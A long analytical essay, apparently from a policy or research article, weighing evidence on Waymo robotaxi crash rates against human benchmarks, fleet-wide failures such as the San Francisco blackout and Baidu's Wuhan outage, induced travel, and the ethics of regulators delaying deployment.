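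Finally, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to police, which federal researchers estimate make up 32 percent of injury crashes. If that estimate is too high, so is the benchmark. But without any correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower. The figures for serious injuries and airbags contain no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

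Waymo's employees published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type for Waymo where human drivers would have had 404. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48 percent, which makes sense because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

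### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that NHTSA has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021, which include minor scrapes that an ordinary driver would not report. They removed trivial crashes from the machine's side rather than adding unreported ones to the human side. To do this, they read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads, from all companies, only 22 percent met that standard or came close.

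Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to the company's own figure.

Despite that agreement, the human benchmarks for San Francisco differ widely. According to Teoh and colleagues, human drivers there have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gave most weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice is more sensible for comparing drivers on the same streets, but it makes the result depend heavily on the weighting.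 Even against the lower human rate, Waymo's San Francisco cars had 76 percent fewer injury crashes.

The IIHS sample was too small to settle some details. Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes. Its rate of collisions with cyclists was 19 percent higher, based on three collisions, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 62 percent lower to more than three times as high. In Waymo's later and much larger count, its cars had nine injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with the 65 that human drivers would have had.

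### Which human driver?

Both comparisons use the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, looking at their phones or racing. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that being safer than this average is "still an unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a car safe, but they consider it legitimate to measure both how people actually drive and how well a person could drive.

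A cost-of-delay estimate should compare the machine with the driving it would replace. If robotaxis replaced a random sample of American trips, the right comparison would be an average that includes drunk drivers. If they mostly replaced trips by sober people in new cars, that average would overstate the number of lives lost to delay. But the average might instead understate it, since some people take a robotaxi because they have been drinking.

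Nobody can measure a sober driver's crash rate well, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. But federal figures cited by Kalra and Paddock allow a rough bound. Alcohol plays a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent, so removing all such crashes would cut the total by at most 53.5 percent. The same cut would lower the benchmark for serious crashes from 58 to 27, and Waymo's three would still be 89 percent fewer. Police often miss distraction, so an attentive driver may be safer than this estimate suggests, but the benchmark would have to fall from 27 to three to match Waymo's count.

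Insurance claims allow Waymo's cars to be compared with newer human-driven cars, which brake automatically and warn drivers who drift out of their lane. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for drivers overall and 90 percent lower than for drivers of recent models. Little of Waymo's advantage so far therefore comes from comparing it with older cars that lack these features.

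Professional drivers would be a tougher baseline. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College in New York and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with the city's Uber and Lyft drivers, whom they described as 14 times safer than the typical driver. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the researchers found Waymo's cars had fatal or serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times the rate of the city's for-hire fleet. They later retracted the safety comparison, citing discrepancies in the city's data on serious for-hire crashes and in how its agencies defined them.

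The comparison would have been weak even with good data. It compared three Waymo crashes, from anywhere in the country, with 16 in New York. A ratio of 1.5 means that New York's drivers would have had two serious crashes over Waymo's mileage, and a fleet exactly as safe as theirs would have three or more about a third of the time. Such a count is also a poor measure of how well the cars drive. In one of the three crashes, described in Miller (2026), *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025 when a person driving a Tesla at 98 miles an hour hit the line of cars. The Tesla struck another car, killing someone inside, and that car bumped the Waymo.

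The retraction leaves the question open. If professional drivers were 14 times safer than average, they would have had about four serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove, and Waymo's three would be no evidence that it is safer than they are. Waymo argues that no public data allow a reliable comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a range of crash types. A city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace its taxis would need such data more than another comparison with the average driver.

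### What else could explain the gap

Many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so nobody inside can be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crash reports from every American company that files them and found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure was 44 percent when the car had passengers. Empty vehicles thus account for about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash causes injury.

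They account for much less of the difference in how often injuries happen, because Waymo's cars also crash less. As a rough adjustment, if all of Waymo's cars had carried passengers and its injury crashes had risen in the proportion Jang found, from 28 to 44, the 82 percent reduction would shrink to about 72 percent. Waymo points out that an airbag fires whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82 percent.

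The type of road is harder to allow for. In the IIHS study, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. These are shares of crashes, not of driving, but they suggest that Waymo drove more than humans did on slow streets, where collisions do less harm. Weighting by location removes only some of this difference, because a district can contain both fast avenues and quiet side streets. Differences in night driving may bias the comparison against Waymo. Crash rates rise late at night, but the benchmark doesn't account for the hour, and 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers'. If Waymo does more of its driving at night, the benchmark underestimates how often human drivers would crash at the same hours.

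None of this driving took place in significant snow, and Waymo's published comparison still leaves out freeways. The record is evidence about city streets in mild weather, so using it to predict safety on rural highways in winter would be guesswork.

Some critics object that the cars do not drive alone, since they can request help from a person in a remote centre when the software cannot interpret a scene. Waymo replies that outside auditors found that its remote assistance follows the industry's best practices. The help does not bias the injury comparison, because passengers get the cars and the helpers together. But if Waymo doubled its fleet without hiring more helpers, the new service would differ from the one that produced the safety record. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, since federal crash reports use a single category for people who steer a car remotely and people who only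 give it advice.

Software updates pose a similar problem. In a mailing-list message on autonomous vehicle safety, Derek M. Jones (2025) quotes the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who noted that inferring safety from miles driven assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's software changes often, and its figures pool every version since the service began. The company answers that most of the miles are recent, and more than 80 percent were in fact driven after the end of 2024. The results have also been steady. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reports Slotkin's analysis of nearly 100 million miles up to mid-2025, which found 91 percent fewer serious crashes and 80 percent fewer injury crashes. Both reductions are slightly larger now.

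A steady safety record does not guarantee that the next software update will be safe, but injury crashes are common enough to reveal some problems quickly. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars have about three injury crashes, and human drivers would have about 15. An update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would therefore show up within a week or two. A fault that caused only rare, fatal crashes could stay hidden for months. Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as the failure to stop for school buses that led Waymo to recall its software.

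### Who holds the data

Waymo supplies much of the evidence on its own safety. Federal rules require it to report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate if reports seem to be missing, but no national rule requires it to publish its mileage. Overstating its mileage would make Waymo look safer than it is, but its injury rate would reach the human benchmark only if it had driven fewer than 50 million of the 271 million miles it reports.

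Jang's study avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data. In every rear-end collision between two cars, one strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers as a group do each equally often. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The mix doesn't show how often driverless cars crash overall, but it is what one would expect if they rarely cause crashes and most of their crashes result from other people's mistakes.

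The written accounts of crashes are weaker evidence, because operators write them and often leave things out. Jang had a language model classify the accounts and checked its answers against the coded fields in the same reports, which show where each vehicle was hit. The coded fields indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached the same conclusion from the written account in only seven of them. Jang therefore relied on the coded fields for the rear-end comparison. The IIHS researchers had to use the written accounts to judge which crashes were serious enough to count, so even their outside check depends partly on the companies' descriptions. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every account by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. They want federal rules that require companies to report their mileage monthly and by location.

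In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that independent testers should examine driverless cars before companies deploy them widely. They tried their testing method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driverless system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

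### One company's record

Autoware is an extreme case, but it shows why Waymo's data cannot support the general claim that driverless cars are safer. Tesla, Zoox and Waymo use different software, sensors and operating rules, so evidence that one company's product works does not show that another's does. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to Waymo for this reason. They could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because the others publish little or no mileage data.

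Evidence on Cruise, which General Motors owned, suggests that safety can differ greatly between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Cruise with Waymo in San Francisco when Waymo had about a million driverless miles there and Cruise about three quarters of a million. Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile. In the IIHS data, 35 percent of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. Cruise stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

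A regulator who had accepted the cost-of-delay argument for driverless cars in general would have had to let both companies proceed. The argument has to be made separately for each system, and a company can't make it while withholding its mileage.

### The comparison with a medical trial

Slotkin likened Waymo's results to a medical trial that doctors end early. In such a trial, researchers decide before enrolling anyone what they will measure, when they will look at the results, and how large a benefit would justify stopping. They assign patients to the treatment at random. A committee independent of the drug's maker examines the interim results and recommends whether to continue.

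These rules exist because researchers who are impatient for a result can mistake chance for a benefit. Someone who tests a useless drug at the usual 5 percent significance level, and checks the data ten times as patients accumulate, has about a 19 percent chance of seeing an apparent benefit at least once. Even when a drug works, stopping early tends to exaggerate its effect, because the trial ends when the results look unusually good, which is partly due to chance. If a drug cuts deaths by 20 percent and the researchers stop as soon as they see a 40 percent cut, they will publish an estimate twice as large as the true effect.

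Waymo's results do not seem to suffer much from this problem, because the counting continued after the early favorable results. A study of the first 7.1 million miles found 80 percent fewer injury crashes, and after 271 million miles the reduction is 82 percent. An effect due largely to early luck would have shrunk. Waymo also says that it publishes its benchmarks in advance and waits to make comparisons until it has driven enough miles for a meaningful result, which is close to what a trial's designers do. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, finds the consistency across cities reassuring.

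The comparison with a clinical trial fails in other respects. Nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo or human drivers. Waymo chose the cities and streets, and its customers chose the trips, so researchers have to correct for those choices with whatever data they can find. The system being tested also changes with each software release. The IIHS can publish a critical study, but no independent committee both sees all the data as they come in and has the authority to halt Waymo's expansion.

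When a trial ends, doctors also make a narrower decision than the one Slotkin wants. They give the drug to the comparison group, whose patients have the same disease as those it has already helped. The closest equivalent would be to let Waymo carry more people on the streets where it already drives, and the evidence for that is good. Taking the cars to Minneapolis in winter is more like prescribing the drug for a different disease, and doctors would normally ask for another trial before doing that.

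### Injuries and deaths

For injuries, the first two premises of the cost-of-delay argument now hold for Waymo on the kinds of city streets it has driven. The reduction in injuries persists with a different counting method, with drunk and distracted drivers removed from the benchmark, and with a rough correction for empty cars. Its exact size is uncertain, and whether it would hold in a comparison with professional drivers is unknown.

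Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to reach a statistically significant result on deaths, and it publishes no separate count of fatal crashes. Kelly McGuinness, one of the Hunter College researchers, also told Nessen that the cars "just haven't driven enough". The IIHS found no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. But human drivers in those areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and a fleet with the same rate would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

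The newer figures allow a tighter estimate. At that human rate, a fleet driving 271 million miles would be in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's count is at least one, since the San Francisco pile-up killed someone, and is very unlikely to be more than three, because its total of three serious crashes includes the fatal ones. The pile-up should be counted even though the Waymo was standing still, since the human figure also includes blameless drivers. If only one crash was fatal, the result is statistically significant, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have one or fewer fatal crashes less than 2 percent of the time. If all three were fatal, luck can't be ruled out, because such a fleet would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time.

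More driving could soon settle whether Waymo is safer. If its count of fatal crashes stays at three, Waymo would need about 350 million miles to show that it is, and at 4 million miles a week it would have reached that distance in mid-November 2026. But this depends on the estimate that human drivers would have had six fatal crashes. If the slower streets where Waymo drives are only half as deadly as the IIHS average, human drivers would have had about three there, and a count of one to three for Waymo would not show that it is safer.

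There are other reasons to expect fewer deaths. Waymo's engineers simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. It also does not speed or drive drunk, and a driver that causes so few serious injuries probably causes fewer deaths than normal too. But this is an inference from injuries and simulations, while the totals that campaigners quote are in lives. Multiplying America's road deaths by 95 percent applies a result about serious injuries on some city streets to deaths on every road.

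## Why a safer machine may not make a safer system

Even if every trip in a driverless car is safer than the same trip with a human driver, more people could die once the cars are common. Thousands of cars running the same software may fail together. People may travel more because riding is easier than driving, or they may give up trains and buses that are safer still. Officials may also neglect cheaper measures that would have saved more lives.

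### When many cars fail together

If 10,000 driverless cars each have a 1-in-10,000 chance every year of developing a fault that kills one person, and the faults are independent, they kill one person a year on average. Nobody dies in about 37 percent of years, and more than ten people die in about one year in 100 million. If all 10,000 cars instead share a single fault that has the same yearly chance of appearing and kills one person per car, the average is still one death a year. But nobody dies in nearly every year, and 10,000 people die at once when the fault appears. This is an extreme case of correlated failure, in which many units fail at the same time because they share software, data or infrastructure.

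The basic cost-of-delay formula gives the same result for both fleets because it uses only averages. But the second fleet's safety record is much weaker evidence of its true risk. Even if the shared fault were ten times as likely, so that it killed ten people a year on average, the fleet would have a 99 percent chance of going ten years without a death. Kalra and Paddock's estimates of how far cars must be driven to demonstrate their safety treat each mile as a separate test. That is reasonable for independent faults, but if a fault appears only when a whole city loses power, a million miles on ordinary days do not test for it.

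On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across large parts of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in uncertain cases a car sends a request to a remote helper and waits for confirmation that it may proceed. Answers normally come quickly, but that evening so many requests arrived at once that the helpers fell behind, and cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the backlog of requests added to the congestion.

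A queue like this can grow very fast. Suppose the helpers can answer 20 requests a minute. If 19 arrive each minute, a car waits about a minute. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last will wait 15 minutes. An increase of less than a third in requests has made the wait 15 times as long.

In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, and in more than 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Requests began to accumulate at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

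Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves. The city's transport agency, the SFMTA, reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. At a hearing in March, the city's emergency chief, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The known cases are few, but crash statistics would miss this kind of harm even if it were large. If a robotaxi blocks a junction and delays a fire engine by ten minutes, a person who dies in the fire does not count as a traffic death.

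The blackout also showed that a rule that is safe for one car can be dangerous for a fleet. Hundreds of cars that stop together because they are unsure can close a district, even though a single car doing so rarely hurts anyone. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, saw pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this is difficult if a company manages each car as though it were alone.

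Smith had been vice-chair of a federal advisory committee that warned about dark traffic signals and slow remote help a year before the blackout. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), he told senators that the outage had affected only part of one city, and that a regional blackout, a large earthquake or a mass evacuation would be many orders of magnitude worse. Such an event could also happen when far more people depend on the cars to get away.

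A similar failure followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road, some on overpasses. Gioino reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). They reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

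*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026) traces the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which made each car carry out its safety procedure and stop where it was. Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, though its cars were back on some outlying roads by then, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (FintecDaily, 2026). Because the Chinese government stopped issuing new robotaxi permits to any company until July, as San Vicente reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026), Baidu's fault also delayed all its competitors.

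An attacker could cause a shared failure on purpose and choose the worst moment for it. *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added graffiti-like marks to a stop sign and image-recognition software read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. That trick affects only cars that pass the sign, but someone who gained control of a company's software-update servers could reach every car the company owns. Miles driven are almost no guide to how likely this is, because a fleet may drive a billion miles before anyone capable of such an attack tries it.

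### One fix for every car

Defenders of driverless cars reply that a single software update can correct a fault shared by thousands of cars. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus, by contrast, may never learn from the mistake, as Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* argues.

Waymo's school-bus recall is the best test of this reply. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other vehicles would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a bus then calculated that they were in the bus's way, and drove on. All 3,067 cars with the software had the fault. The first known case came on 22 September, engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo had fixed every car by 17 November.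 Waymo received 12 citations, and none of the cars hit anyone.

No government could retrain 3,067 human drivers in eight weeks, but Waymo's software correction did not stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. Austin's school district reported five more cases in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not yet have received the new version, but that cannot explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. An earlier update had introduced the fault, so the updates that let a company correct every car can also spread a fault to all of them.

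A fleet-wide fix is most useful against faults that appear in a few cars at a time before they do serious harm. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because some had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. Skeptic counts 13 incidents, with no crashes or injuries, so Waymo had a warning it could act on. A failure that hits the whole fleet at once gives no such warning. After the blackout, Waymo set up alerts for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that a district has lost power. Those changes should help in the next blackout, but on 4 July 2026 its cars blocked traffic in San Francisco, this time because they had run out of charge (Popa 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*).

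Companies and regulators can limit shared failures without keeping the cars off the road. Waymo sent out its school-bus correction gradually over 12 days. Releasing every update this way would delay the good ones a little, but a bad one would reach fewer cars before someone noticed. Cities can also license several companies. If five companies with separate software each run 2,000 cars, one fault can disable 2,000 cars instead of 10,000. Such faults would occur about five times as often, so the average harm would be the same, but ambulances could still get through. Separate software does not help if all five companies depend on the same mobile network. A draft national standard in China would address this by requiring cars to cope on their own when communications or remote help fail.

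In RAND's most favourable conditions, driverless cars that are 90 percent safer drive 80 percent of American miles and save about 26,600 lives a year. A shared failure that struck once every 50 years would have to kill 1.3 million people to cancel that benefit. Stalled cars in a blackout would kill far fewer. A cyberattack on moving cars across the whole country might kill that many, but nobody has a sound way of estimating its probability. Shared failures are therefore mostly a reason to deploy the cars differently, with staged updates and a tested plan for clearing the streets. They become a reason to stop a fleet from growing when the company cannot show what its cars will do if they lose contact with its staff.

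### More driving

Traffic researchers measure danger in deaths per mile or in deaths per head of population. The two are linked:

deaths per head = deaths per mile × miles per head

In 2024 the United States had 1.19 road deaths per 100 million miles, and Americans drove about 9,700 miles each, so there were about 11.5 deaths per 100,000 people. A safer driver lowers the number of deaths per mile. But if safer and more comfortable cars also lead people to travel more miles, deaths per person may not fall. Koopman told Zipper that "civilized countries" judge their roads by deaths per person.

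He is right if the aim is to count deaths, which is the stated aim of the cost-of-delay argument. But deaths per head leave out what people gain from travelling. A blind man who can now visit his daughter every week has accepted a small risk for something he values, though some of the added risk falls on pedestrians who never agreed to it.

Extra travel caused by easier or cheaper driving is called induced travel. As in Zipper's example of a car that is 20 percent safer, enough of it can cancel a safety gain. If machines cut deaths per mile by a proportion x, the gain disappears once they drive k extra miles for each human mile they replace:

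k = x / (1 − x)

| Cut in deaths per mile | Extra miles per mile replaced that cancel it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |

Forecasts of induced travel vary widely. Litman cites a 2026 meta-analysis by Naz and Mattingly that puts the increase in total driving at about 6 percent, but he expects 10 to 30 percent under current policies. When researchers gave families a free chauffeur to imitate a self-driving car, the families' vehicle travel rose by 80 percent, though a free service probably exaggerates the effect. Another study found that Tesla owners who used Autopilot drove nearly 5,000 more miles a year than those who did not, but people who already drive long distances have more reason to use it.

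If machines did all the driving and total travel grew by 30 percent, they would have to be more than 23 percent safer than human drivers to make the roads safer overall. If they replaced only half of human driving and total travel grew by the same amount, they would add 0.6 miles for every mile replaced and would have to be more than 37.5 percent safer. Cars that only just met RAND's 10 percent threshold would fall short in both cases. Kalra and Groves's model has a setting for induced travel, although Litman says they ignored it. He is right that such a low threshold leaves little room for it.

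Robotaxis also add miles by driving around empty. Zipper reports that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. If every passenger would otherwise have driven their own car, the total distance driven would double, and robotaxis would have to be more than 50 percent safer per mile to reduce crashes overall. Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, so even over twice the distance they would have 64 percent fewer. A smaller safety advantage would be enough if the passenger would otherwise have called an Uber, since more than 40 percent of ride-hailing mileage is empty too, according to a study that Litman cites.

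Robotaxis compare less favorably when their passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train, because the switch takes no human driver off the road. Suppose a bus passenger runs a tenth of the risk per mile of someone in an ordinary car. A robotaxi five times as safe as the ordinary car would then double that passenger's risk. The switch could also raise other people's risk, because a transit agency with fewer passengers may cut services and push them into cars.

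Passengers may also behave less carefully. Henry Liu, who directs a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, suggested to Zipper that robotaxi passengers will often leave their seat belts off, as many ride-hailing passengers already do. Belts cut deaths among people in ordinary cars by 45 percent, according to NHTSA figures in The New Republic, so a person who stops wearing one is about 1.8 times as likely to die. If a robotaxi cut deaths per mile by only 20 percent, going without a belt would more than cancel the gain for that passenger. If it cut them by 80 percent, the unbelted passenger would still be 64 percent safer than a belted one in an ordinary car. An operator can easily address this by making the ride conditional on everyone wearing a belt.

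Some changes in behaviour would save lives. A cheap robotaxi outside a bar may keep a drunk driver off the road, and households that can hail a car may give up their own and travel less.

City totals do not yet show the net effect of robotaxis on safety. The New Republic reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries and 28 deaths in 2023, and 2,907 injuries and 27 deaths in 2025. These figures are weak evidence against robotaxis, because robotaxis account for a small share of the city's driving and many other things changed in those two years. But the figures are a good reason to distrust claims that a few thousand cars have already made American cities visibly safer.

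Induced travel substantially weakens the case for cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. For cars as safe as Waymo's seem to be, it reduces the number of lives saved but is very unlikely to cause a net increase in deaths. Governments can limit induced travel by charging for road use, especially for trips without passengers, and by giving buses and shared rides priority.

### Other ways to save lives

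Even cars that reduce deaths overall may not be the best way to reduce them. Smith told the Senate in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026) that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and that a resident of South Carolina is ten times as likely to die in a crash as someone in Britain. The British comparison is per person, so it partly reflects how much South Carolinians drive. Smith noted that the safer countries do not owe their lower death rates to automated vehicles. He thinks Americans are dying because their country is careless about road safety in general, and that its caution about automated driving has little to do with it.

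Zipper points to Helsinki and Oslo, which have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying in traffic, even though neither city had robotaxis. Local leaders credited lower speed limits, wider sidewalks, higher charges for cars and stricter enforcement.

Halving American road deaths would roughly match Canada's death rate and save about 18,300 lives a year at the 2025 toll. Driverless cars that were 90 percent safer than human drivers would have to cover 56 percent of all miles driven in the United States to save as many. The country has 285 million registered vehicles, according to The New Republic, and only a few thousand of them are robotaxis.

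But a country can do both. Suppose the United States first halved its road death rate by ordinary means and then let self-driving cars that were 90 percent safer take over 80 percent of the driving. The cars would save about 13,200 lives a year, compared with 26,400 if the death rate had not been halved first, and the two policies together would save about 31,500.

The ordinary measures are also harder to adopt than they look. Zipper thinks many would be cheap and quick, and a city can lower a speed limit faster than it can replace its cars. But rules for vehicles take much longer to have their full effect. Ann Carlson, who ran NHTSA for part of the Biden administration, told The New Republic that Americans keep their cars so long that a new safety feature might take 25 years to reach every car. Seat belts were proven effective decades ago, yet the country still has no national law requiring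 people to wear them. If a politician refuses robotaxis because speed cameras would save more lives, those lives are saved only if the cameras are installed.

There are some signs that robotaxis are not giving officials the excuse to wait that Zipper worries about. Gioino reports that California, which has more experience with robotaxis than almost any other state, is one of four states whose laws require transport agencies to offset increases in driving. Under such a law, Colorado has moved $900 million from highway expansion to rapid bus lines. These laws show that a state can allow robotaxis and still try to reduce driving, though they don't show what officials would have done without the cars.

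Other ways to make roads safer weaken the case for driverless cars when they compete with the cars for something scarce, such as road space or public money. A permit to operate uses little besides officials' time. But a lane reserved for automated cars takes space from buses and bicycles, and a subsidy takes money that could have paid for safer crossings. A city should grant either one only if the cars would save more lives than the bus lane or the crossings would.

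## Who answers for deaths from deploying and from waiting

If a city council refuses to permit robotaxis that are safer than the drivers they would replace, some people will die because of that decision. According to the fifth premise of the cost-of-delay argument, the council is answerable for those deaths, even though it doesn't kill anyone directly. A company is also answerable when its car kills someone. People disagree about whether the two kinds of death should count equally.

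### Whether refusing a permit is like letting someone die

The case for counting deaths from deploying and deaths from waiting equally starts from the regulator's position. Some people will die in crashes with self-driving cars if the regulator approves them, and others will die in crashes with human drivers if it refuses. The regulator has the legal power to choose, a staff to study the evidence and a duty to protect everyone on the road. Waiting is therefore a policy that it has to justify by the results, as it would approval. The deaths from waiting are just as real, although they are harder to mourn because most of the victims are known only as statistics.

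The main philosophical objection is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Pushing a stranger into a canal is worse than walking past one who is drowning, even if the stranger dies either way. By the same reasoning, a company whose car kills a pedestrian has done harm, while a regulator who waits has at most allowed it. Putting the cars on the road might then be unjustified even if they save slightly more people than they kill.

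This distinction doesn't fit permits well. A government that declines to buy driverless buses resembles the passer-by. A government that forbids a company from running them at the company's own expense is more like someone who holds back a rescuer on the canal bank, and most people would blame that person much more than the passer-by. The regulator can answer that the rescuer might injure bystanders on the way to the water. Robotaxis do endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and protecting pedestrians is the regulator's job. But whether that justifies forbidding the cars depends on how many people they would hurt and how many they would save.

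A regulator who approves the cars does not do the killing either. Smith told the Senate that the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles are their drivers. If so, the company does the harm when its car kills someone, and the government has only permitted the company to drive, as it permits the human drivers it licenses. The distinction between doing and allowing may give the company a stricter duty than the regulator, but it gives the regulator no reason to prefer deaths caused by people to deaths caused by machines.

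Another objection is that human drivers cause the crashes that happen during a delay. If a drunk driver kills a cyclist in a city without robotaxis, the driver is to blame, and no judge should shorten the sentence because the council voted to delay them. But officials make road policy because they know some people drive badly, so they can share the blame. A council that leaves a traffic light broken for a year shares responsibility for the crashes there, even if a more careful driver would have avoided each one.

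The best defence of waiting is that regulators should act on evidence. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a congressional subcommittee that no independently vetted data showed automated driving to be safer, and warned against a "manufactured urgency" to pass laws that favoured the industry. That was a reasonable position in July 2023. Waymo has since driven hundreds of millions of miles on city streets, so it would now be a poor reason to keep Waymo off similar streets. How much blame an official deserves depends on what the official knew at the time, as with Frances Kelsey's decision on thalidomide.

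Regulators also have some control over what they know. Most companies still publish little or no mileage data. If a regulator can demand the figures but does not, the lack of evidence is partly its own fault and is a weaker excuse for waiting.

### When the machine kills different people

The cost-of-delay formula subtracts one death rate from another, so it does not show who dies. Suppose 100 people a year die in a city's crashes, and machines would cut the number to 20. Those 20 need not be among the original 100. If only five of them are, the machines save 95 people and kill 15 who would otherwise have lived.

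Before anyone knows who the 15 will be, every resident may face a lower risk with the machines than without them. If so, every resident has good reason to want them, including those who will be among the 15. People have a much stronger complaint if their group's risk goes up so that other people's can go down, as happened to children with early airbags.

An airbag has to fill before a person's head hits the dashboard or steering wheel. According to Science Serving Society, the bag can strike someone sitting too close at up to 150 miles an hour. American rules encouraged especially forceful designs. Only 14 percent of drivers wore seat belts in 1983, and carmakers later had to pass a test in which a car with unbelted dummies hit a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour. A bag that filled fast enough to stop an unbelted adult could fracture the skull of a baby in a rear-facing seat or kill a short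 driver who sat close to the wheel.

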